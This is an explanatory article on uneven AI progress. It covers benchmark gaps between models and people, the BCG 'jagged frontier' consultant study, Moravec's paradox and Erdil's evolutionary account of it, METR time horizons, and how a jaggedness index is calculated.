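# Uneven progress in AI: why systems match people at some tasks long before others

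## What does it mean for AI progress to be uneven?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is uneven because AI systems come to match people at different tasks at different times, in an order that doesn't match how difficult people find them. A system may outdo specialists at one kind of work and fail at another that most adults do without thinking. People usually call this "jaggedness". The roboticist Hans Moravec made a version of this observation in 1988, but it matters more now because forecasts about jobs, scientific research and the dangers of AI depend on which tasks systems master early and how long the others take.

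GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2026, shows this unevenness in visual tasks. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), an evaluation of six frontier models (the most capable ones available), Astra beat specialised software by 10.7 points at detecting objects and by 4.3 points at segmentation, which means marking out exactly which part of an image belongs to which object. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on more everyday questions about pictures and short video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why a person stopped running after a bus. The twenty people who took the test got 93.1% of its 522 questions right, while Astra got 53.6%.

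The other 24 models in the test all scored lower. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 46.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 44.6%. Google's only entries were its lighter Flash models, not its largest ones. Astra's score dropped to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so guesswork explains little of its original score. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models and attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to a failure to infer something out of view, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

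### How developers make a model, and how researchers score it

Astra is a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers (weights) that turns an input into a continuation of it. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then tune it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. For some years the rewards came from human ratings. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) that another major stage arrived in 2025, with rewards from automatic checks. In an extract that Willison (2025) published, he gives mathematics and coding puzzles as examples. Models that practise on them learn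 to break a problem into intermediate steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Making one involves a lot of selection. The annotators for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review removed 85% of them. Many of the rejected questions tested only eyesight or had disputable answers. A question survived only if the reviewers agreed unanimously on its answer, which helps ensure that people score high.

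### Gaps, profiles and jaggedness

A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, from reading a clock to running a research project. The human baseline is the group of people researchers compare a system with, and the system reaches human parity when it does the task as well as that group. Until then, the shortfall is its capability gap, which is 39.5 points for Astra on the everyday questions. Parity lag is the time between a system reaching parity on one task and reaching it on another. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* reports that Astra performs at human level on spatial reasoning in two dimensions. Astra has yet to match people on the questions about parked cars and missed buses, so the lag between those two abilities is still growing.

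A capability profile sets a system's scores on many tasks side by side. The results of Guo and colleagues contain a small one, here in percentages of correct answers with the gap in points:

| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 97.0 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9 | 53.6 | 41.3 |
| Social | 89.1 | 46.1 | 43.0 |
| Abstract and contextual | 89.2 | 55.6 | 33.6 |

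Astra did worst on the social questions, but people also did worse on those than on the questions about time and space, so part of Astra's drop is shared with people. People's scores fell by about the same amount on the abstract questions, while Astra's hardly fell, and Astra came closest to matching people on those questions.

This is why a definition of jaggedness has to refer to people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody is equally good at everything and that even averages over many people have peaks and valleys. It counts a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people, however uneven its raw scores look, or if it falls equally far below people at everything. Jaggedness is the unevenness that remains after each score is compared with the human one,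 and the paper proposes an index that expresses it as a single number. By that standard, Astra is fairly smooth within the table, because its four gaps lie within ten points of one another and its overall score alone is uncertain by about four points either way. The jaggedness appears when these results are compared with its object detection.

How jagged a model looks therefore depends on what goes into the profile. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose. Psychologists' catalogues of mental abilities have only ten to twenty broad headings, so they are easy to take in, but a good score under "memory" or "reasoning" may not carry over to practical work. Lists of practical skills are closer to what users care about but can be too long to manage (one European catalogue has about 14,000 skills). Records of what people actually use AI for would suit policymakers, but those uses change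 as the technology spreads.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI systems. This difference causes practical trouble because people rely on the human pattern when they judge one another. An employer who sees an applicant solve a difficult problem, for example, can reasonably assume that the applicant can also count the chairs in the room.

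Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition doesn't specify which tasks such a system would be good or bad at. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. She added that this is compatible with severe disruption in the short run, and with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks.

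### What "human level" depends on

Comparing an AI system with people requires choosing which people. Morris and colleagues discuss two main candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts in the task. Figures for ordinary adults are easier to find, but experts are the better comparison for economic or safety concerns. A bank's security team, for example, needs to know how a model compares with a skilled programmer and has little use for a comparison with the average adult. The choice can vary even within one system's profile. In the paper's worked example, a Google model scores above an expert average in mathematics and below a general human average on visual puzzles, so the two results are measured against different baselines.

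Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Astra led with 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting. A model got credit for a question if any one of three attempts was right. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is 0.657 for *p* = 0.3. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly per attempt would therefore score about the same as Astra, as would one that always solved the same two thirds of the questions and never the rest. Astra's average success rate per attempt must therefore lie between about 30% and 65.6%. The human standard was much stricter, since a question entered the benchmark only if three people, working independently, all answered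 it correctly.

That scoring rule raises the models' scores, but the choice of questions lowers them. After checking that people could answer the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. The 27.5% is therefore a score on only the remaining counting problems, and it overstates how far models trail people at counting in general. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* lists object counting among the things that all six of its models do well. Both findings can be true, so "AI cannot count" and "AI can count" are equally poor summaries, and anyone claiming parity needs to specify the test.

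The comparison with people also depends on what tools the system may use. Guo and colleagues let models manipulate the images with software tools, which narrowed the gap without closing it. Morris and colleagues' method compares a model alone with unaided people, though they concede that in practice both will have calculators, search engines and code. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy traces much of the public disagreement about AI to differences of this sort. Some people formed their opinion from a free chatbot's silly mistakes, while others use the latest models inside software that equips the models for long programming jobs, so the two groups reach opposite judgments.

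A model's score might also change with the time it is allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of work on a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task in simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%. Extra effort does not make up for the models' weakness on the everyday visual questions, where Astra scored 53.6% at its maximum reasoning setting with a single attempt at each question.

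### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The image of a jagged edge comes from a 2023 experiment, published in its final form as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026). In it, 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level, did realistic consulting tasks. Everyone first did a task without AI, which measured individual skill. They were then randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4 (the best model available at the time), or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it.

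About half of the consultants (385) worked on a new shoe for a neglected market. The job had 18 parts, from listing ideas and dividing up the market to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to requests of this kind. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher on average. Those who had done worse on the opening task gained the most.

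The other 373 received a business case modelled on those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything necessary, but details in a set of interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted the case until GPT-4 got it wrong unless a person gave it substantial guidance. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting advice. For the two AI groups combined, the share was 19 percentage points lower than for consultants without AI. (The abstract mistakenly has "19% less likely"; the relative drop is about 23%.) The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the correct answer found their recommendations, even the wrong ones,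 more coherent and persuasive.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the result by describing the boundary of what AI does well as a jagged frontier. Among tasks that professionals consider equally hard, some fall inside it and others outside. The gains and the loss fit that description, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests. It compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it measured the effect of relying on GPT-4 rather than how GPT-4 alone compares with people. The loss comes from a single task, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it cannot show how common such failures were. The researchers' preregistered plan did not mention a jagged frontier. The experiment is stronger evidence about reliance, because able people with bonuses at stake, working in their own field, did worse on that task with the tool than colleagues did without it.

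Karpathy used a similar phrase, "jagged intelligence", in a social media post on 25 July 2024. His example was a leading model that had just failed to say which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note for the American Dialect Society, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 working paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. Press accounts such as *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credit Karpathy with the term. They also quote his qualification that he was judging both the successes and the failures "by human standards", a comparison that Morris and colleagues later built into their definition.

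The examples of uneven progress have become outdated faster than the word used to describe it. The consultant paper cites basic mathematics as a task that ought to be easy for a machine but that some language models did poorly. Mollick's later article in One Useful Thing, *The Shape of AI*, lists very hard mathematics among the things AI now does well, and gives simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as weak spots.

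## Why would one system not match people at every task at the same time?

An AI that masters very hard mathematics before simple visual puzzles seems strange only if we assume that machines find the same things difficult as people do. There is a short argument against that assumption that doesn't depend on how today's models work.

### The argument against simultaneous parity

A person's skill at a task comes from practice and from a brain shaped by particular evolutionary pressures, which suits some tasks well but is poorly used by others. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025), an essay, gives the extreme case of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, which takes a few million trivial operations. One such multiplication would take a person weeks, while a cheap smartphone does more of them in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The task is simple, and people seem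 slow at it because they are using an enormous brain to handle one digit at a time.

A model's skill comes from other sources. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists three in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024): compute (the amount of calculation), data and algorithms. Adding good code to the training data makes a model better at programming, and the size of that improvement doesn't depend on how well human programmers do their jobs.

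If a system's progress at each task is drawn as a curve over the years, human level is a point somewhere on each curve, and there is no reason for the system to reach all those points at the same time. Hans Moravec roughly estimated the computing power needed to match people in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). By comparing the retina with computer-vision programs, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. He put a person's power at general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. On these figures, matching the best human chess player took at least three trillion times as much computing power as matching a person at calculation.

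Better algorithms can greatly shift the point at which a system matches people at a task. Newman points out that Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a laptop, would easily beat today's best players, partly because it now includes neural networks. But better chess algorithms don't shift that point for arithmetic or cooking.

Because progress is uneven, by the time a machine is at least as good as people at everything, it will be much better than them at many things. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, drew this conclusion and suggested that the first "human-level" machine would look more like a very superhuman one. It also warned that predictions about human-level AI might come true before any machine strictly qualified.

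A system can also match people on quality and on price at different times. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any cost from one that does it as cheaply. In an example from Newman's essay, OpenAI's o3 model reportedly scored 92% in December 2024 on a public set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The run cost about $2,900 a puzzle, and Newman says he usually sees the key idea within ten seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% at 52 cents a puzzle.

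### A simple model of parity times

If a system starts *d* units below people at a task and gains *s* units a year, it matches them after *d*/*s* years. The table shows this for three tasks with different starting gaps and the same rate of progress.

| Task | Starting gap | Gain per year | Parity | Position in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Year 2 | 9 units above people |
| B | 5 | 1 | Year 5 | 6 units above people |
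| C | 11 | 1 | Year 11 | Level with people |

The parity lag between A and C is nine years. If developers double the rate of progress, the system reaches parity after 1, 2.5 and 5.5 years, so the lag between A and C halves to 4.5 years. But the profile is no smoother, because the system is still nine units above people at A when it matches them at C.

The lags can be much longer if progress is faster on some tasks than on others. If the system gains only 0.25 units a year on C but still gains one unit a year on A and B, it takes 44 years to match people at C. By then it is 42 units above people at A.

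For all three tasks to reach parity in year 5, the yearly gains would have to be 0.4, 1 and 2.2 units, in exact proportion to the starting gaps. Developers put extra work into conspicuous weaknesses, which pushes the rates toward those proportions, but they would match exactly only by coincidence.

The units need some care, because a percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a formula that deals with this:

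score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If people score *h* on the benchmark, solving for C gives the capability at which a model matches them:

C = D + (1/α) ln(*h*/(1 − *h*))

On the everyday visual questions from the previous section, people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. By this formula, Astra is 2.46/α units behind people. The same 39.5-point gap centred on 50% would be only 1.67/α units, so Astra is about 50% further behind than the raw gap might suggest.

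The formula assumes that one number captures everything a model can do. This is a strong version of a general factor, a single dimension behind much of the variation in models' scores. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is false and adopts it for simplicity. Even if it were true, models would match people at different times on different benchmarks, because D, α and *h* vary by benchmark.

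METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, provides real data for such a model. Its usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, here 50%. Length means the time a skilled human would need. Horizons have tended to grow exponentially, so it is natural to measure the gaps between them in doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025 the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for mathematics and programming, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At three doublings a year, that is a lag of 1.8 to 2.2 years, in line with METR's estimate of about two.

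Progress was far slower in driving, where Tesla's software took about 20 months to double its time horizon, compared with about three months for contest mathematics. Six doublings would take ten years at Tesla's pace and a year and a half at the pace of mathematics. METR describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy, and the estimate for computer use rested on very few such results. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which would take a little over three years at four months each and almost 17 years at 20 months each.

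Among other omissions, the model treats the rates of progress as independent, though training on one task can improve a system at others. Progress on a task may also level off below human level, in which case *d*/*s* gives a date for a match that never happens. METR saw no clear slowdown in any field it examined, though it notes that people may build benchmarks mostly where they expect quick progress.

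Sudden jumps are harder to account for. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 magazine article by the computer scientist Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Anyone estimating *s* for those tasks from the preceding years would have got a number close to zero and a parity date centuries away. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works for tasks a system can already do to some degree, and that forecasts about other tasks should start from what the human brain needs to do them.

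### Moravec's paradox

The parity-time model uses the gaps and rates as inputs, and Moravec proposed a way to predict them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage and its explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec thought that seeing and walking feel effortless because the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement are the product of a billion years of evolution. He thought that abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old, feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

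Ten years later, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. He was describing the order in which machines would catch up, and did not think any human ability was permanently safe.

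Moravec originally contrasted reasoning with perception and movement. People often repeat a stronger version, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, but his contrast implies nothing about tasks such as predicting share prices.

### Erdil's version

Erdil accepts the core of Moravec's explanation but thinks a skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Communication is very old, for example, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. His fuller account begins with what evolution could have stored in the genome.

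The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per pair would give 750. By either figure, the synapses would need more than 100,000 times as much space, so the genome cannot contain the settings of an adult brain. It has room for a general layout, a way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. Moravec's 1998 paper contains a brief version of this argument.

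On this view, designing a network and its training method corresponds to evolution, and training the network corresponds to a person's lifetime. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, which puts a lifetime's training compute at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The training compute of the largest AI models passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023, and these models learn from far more data than any person takes in.

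If models have as much compute as the brain and more data, and people still do some things better, the brain must use better algorithms for those things. Erdil expects to find them in skills that are old, because natural selection works slowly, and in which being better helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement fit this description. Human reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that communicating well helped an animal little when its companions communicated badly, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop quickly.

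Erdil argues that the pattern surprises people because they judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest, or of themselves. Long and intense selection leaves little variation in a skill, so almost everyone is about equally good at it and it looks easy. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. Erdil therefore treats a large gap between the typical person and the best, among people with equal training, as a sign that AI will automate the task early.

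This sign is hard to read in practice. Nearly everyone practises walking and seeing all day, while few people practise mathematics for more than an hour or two, so equal training is rare. There is also no common scale for comparing the spread of walking ability with that of mathematical ability. Erdil calls the measure one signal among many. He also admits that his argument assumes evolution had room to keep improving old skills. He cites AI's poor performance at some of those skills as evidence for this assumption, which is slightly circular because the theory is meant to explain that performance.

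The theory mainly addresses the human side of the comparison. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. An animal that fails badly at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution pushes animals towards general competence. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no comparable penalty. Its training rewards imitation of human text, success on chosen problems and the approval of users, and can leave it weak at tasks where none of these applies.

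### How the predictions have fared

Erdil listed the kinds of work he expected AI to take over first, partly or wholly, and the kinds he expected to be harder to automate.

| Kind of work | Prediction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Recent skill with large differences between researchers; developers can pay for or generate the missing data |
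| Software engineering | Early | Recent skill; plenty of code to learn from |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | No older than language; many examples; large differences between artists |
| Parts of senior management | Early, though people keep the posts | People are bad at running large organisations and vary greatly; data are scarce |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

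He didn't count every in-person job as safe. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but their jobs require little complex perception or dexterity.

Mathematics and software have progressed as he expected. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for contest mathematics, science questions and programming, doubling every two to six months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record of software tasks and warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

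However, these forecasts were not especially daring. Newman reported in February 2025, less than two months after Erdil's article, that the newest models could already solve about a quarter of the problems on two exams designed to be extremely hard for specialists.

Mathematics and programming are also poor tests of Erdil's theory. Both are recent skills, but they also suit training with automatic checks (verifiable rewards), so AI's rapid progress in them fits either explanation. Art and management would be better tests, because they too are recent but a computer can't easily check the results. Early success there would favour his theory, and a long delay would favour the explanation based on automatic checks.

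Neither has a comparable measure. METR's method requires data on how long each task takes a person and how often models succeed at it, but it is not clear what would count as success for a novel. METR also points out that benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

The evidence on perception is mixed. Driving improved slowly in METR's data, and Astra remains far behind people on everyday visual questions. Object detection fits the evolutionary explanation less well. Erdil gives drawing a box around every cat in a photograph as an example of a task that is easy for people, and he says that software matched people at this kind of task in the 2010s, years before fluent chatbots. Seeing is much older than language, so it should have taken longer, though detecting objects is only a small part of seeing.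 Erdil could also say that abundant data made up for weaker algorithms, since he expects AI to advance early where it has a large advantage in data. But a theory that allows either explanation can be made to fit most orders of events after they have happened.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's account to the whole American labour market. He had three language models rate more than 19,000 work tasks from a US government database on four qualities: how much performance varies between people, how much training data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering came out most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction came out least exposed.

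The result resembles Erdil's list, but it isn't independent evidence for it. The models rated tasks according to instructions that described the theory, and Schaal acknowledges that examples in those instructions may have influenced their ratings. One example used software debugging to illustrate abundant data. The study also did not compare the ratings with jobs or tasks that AI had taken over. The study is best read as a detailed statement of what the theory predicts.

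### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result depends heavily on which tasks are sampled, and he thinks AI researchers choose them in a biased way.

Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. Programmers solve these, and few people write about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Attention goes to tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, like playing football, and to tasks where AI gives people a useful advantage, like searching the web.

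Selecting which tasks to study can make difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look strongly opposed even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 50 is −1, entirely because of the selection. If they keep five tasks from each of those two groups, it is still −0.67.

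This is a serious problem for the popular version of the paradox, but a less serious one for Moravec's own, which compared machines with people. Share prices are hard to predict, but a program that does no better than chance already matches a person who does no better than chance. A task that is hard for both may therefore have no capability gap. Erdil rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, and that natural selection hides a correlation one would otherwise expect.

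Narayanan also doubts that a machine could acquire abstract reasoning separately from other skills. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks by following explicit rules. Such programs did well in closed settings, where the rules cover everything that can happen, and failed outside them. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually count among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that the limits may instead be a lack of feedback (nobody can instantly grade millions of legal arguments the way a program can grade chess games) or a lack of knowledge about the world.

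If Narayanan is right, the "abstract reasoning parts" of research that Erdil describes may not be so easy to separate from the rest. Success at contest mathematics can't settle this, because mathematics is about as closed a setting as there is. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Both findings support Narayanan's view.

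The errors on the everyday visual questions are harder to interpret because it is unclear which ones count as failures of reasoning. Guo and colleagues attributed very few to faulty reasoning, which seems to show that weak perception held back strong reasoning. But they attributed many more to a failure to infer something out of view, which Narayanan might reasonably call a failure of reasoning too.

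Narayanan's last objection concerns vision, once a standard illustration of the paradox. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, but the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. A skill can thus look intractable for decades and then improve quickly once the hardware arrives, so Narayanan warns against taking comfort from robots' present difficulties. He adds that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago and that such cars are now much safer than human drivers.

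### How closely difficulty matches

Some recent results allow partial versions of the test Narayanan describes. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard people and three AI models found individual puzzles in five families, including mazes and sudoku. The average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models agreed with one another about as much, at 0.60 to 0.72. Agreement between people and GPT varied widely between puzzle families. They agreed closely about which rook puzzles were hard (0.85) but hardly at all about sudoku (0.17, with an uncertainty range from −0.32 to 0.58).

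These figures show whether the mazes that people find hard are also hard for models, but not whether mazes as a whole are harder for models than sudoku. A benchmark that mixes different kinds of work is more useful for that comparison. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the benchmark of computer work, sorted its tasks by how hard they were expected to be for people and counted a task as hard for AI if five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1 on it. The share of tasks that were hard for the models rose with the expected difficulty for people, from 44.4% of the easy tasks to 57.4% of the medium ones and 76.3% of the hardest. The paper attributes the models' trouble with easy tasks to demands on perception and interaction. Astra's later score on the benchmark suggests that fewer tasks would count as hard today.

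*CogToM* (2026), which tests how well models understand what people think and perceive, reports a similar pattern. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. On questions about perception, the experts always agreed, but the models averaged below 30% accuracy. Agreement between experts is only a rough guide to how easy a question is, but the choice of measure is unlikely to explain such a large exception.

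These results are evidence against the popular version of Moravec's paradox. Within one kind of task, people and models often struggle with the same examples, perhaps partly because the models learned from human writing. But some kinds of task are much harder for models than their difficulty for people would suggest, and perception is repeatedly one of them. This pattern is closer to Moravec's original claim, although it doesn't establish that evolution is the cause.

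The argument against simultaneous parity holds whichever explanation is right, because it requires only that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI differ. Suppose the two have the same spread across tasks, measured on the same scale, and a correlation of *r*. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the gaps between them is then √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of either one. This factor would be 2 if the two were perfectly opposed (*r* = −1), as in the popular paradox, and 1.41 if they were unrelated (*r* = 0). It is still 0.77 at a correlation of 0.7, near the top of the averages in the puzzle study, and 0.45 at 0.9. The gaps would all be the same only at a correlation of exactly 1, and even then AI would reach parity on every task at once only if progress were equally fast on all of them.

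## How uneven are current systems, and how is that measured?

The gaps between AI systems and people vary from task to task. A natural measure of this unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps, which the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind uses. The main difficulty is that tests have different units. Ten points on a maths exam may represent a very different amount of skill from ten percentage points on a set of puzzles. The index therefore measures each gap in standard deviations of human scores.

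### The jaggedness index

For each task, the calculation subtracts the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divides the result by the human standard deviation σ. This gives a z-score. A z-score of 2, for example, means that the model is two human standard deviations above the human average. The calculation then clips the z-score, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen limit *C* with the limit itself:

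z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

Morris and colleagues use *C* = 3 as an example. Without a limit, one task at which machines are vastly better than people would swamp all the others, and a task that no person can do might give an infinite value. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √((1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

A perfectly smooth model has an index of zero. With *C* = 3, the highest possible value is 3.

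The paper works through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a competition maths exam on which the human comparison group averaged 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50. The table also includes the model's successor and, for comparison, an imaginary model with perfect scores.

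| Model | Maths | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect score on both tests | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

The maths exam's maximum score explains most of the fall in Gemini's index from 1.50 to 0.91. The exam has only 15 points, so no model can get a z-score above 2.50 on it. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations on the visual reasoning puzzles but could have gained at most 0.51 in maths, so even a perfect exam would have brought the index down to 1.01. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as Gemini becoming smoother, because it improved more in visual reasoning than in maths. Gemini 3 Pro may have improved as much at maths, but its predecessor's score was already too close to the maximum for the exam to measure this.

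The imaginary model has the same problem. It makes no mistakes on either test, yet its index is 0.47 because the tests' maximum scores are different distances above human scores. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-1 is now 98%, which would give an index of 0.51 when combined with a perfect exam score. For the strongest models of late 2026, an index built on these two tests would therefore mostly reflect the tests' maximum scores.

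Clipping can also make a very uneven system look even. If the units in the previous section's model of parity times are human standard deviations, then by year 14 the system is 12, 9 and 3 units above people on the three tasks. Clipping makes all three values 3, so the index is zero, although the standard deviation of the original values is still 3.7, as it was at the start.

The index also depends on which tasks are included. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile consisted of nine maths tests, with a score of 1.99 on each, and one visual test, with a score of −1.02, its index would be 0.90. Changing only the tasks would make its index almost the same as its successor's in the table.

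Dividing by the human standard deviation turns a moderate shortfall into a very large one on tasks where people barely differ. Erdil argued that long natural selection leaves little variation in old skills such as seeing. Suppose that people's scores on the everyday visual questions had a standard deviation of five points (an invented figure). GPT-6 Astra's gap of 39.5 points would then be 7.9 standard deviations, well past the limit. This makes some sense, since such a low score would be very strange in a person. But the index can then be high because people are unusually alike at a task, even if the model's raw scores are fairly even.

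Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, do not endorse either benchmark, and leave measuring particular models to later research. They suggest using medians, which are less sensitive to extreme results, or setting the limit at a meaningful point such as the 99th human percentile (a z-score of 2.3). Neither change would help with a test that has no harder questions left to ask.

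### A profile of ten mental abilities

An earlier profile is much broader. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over a century by analysing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. The profile has ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% would count as AGI. To test them, the paper describes many small tasks, mostly adapted from tests for people, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try these tasks on a system by hand.

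| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
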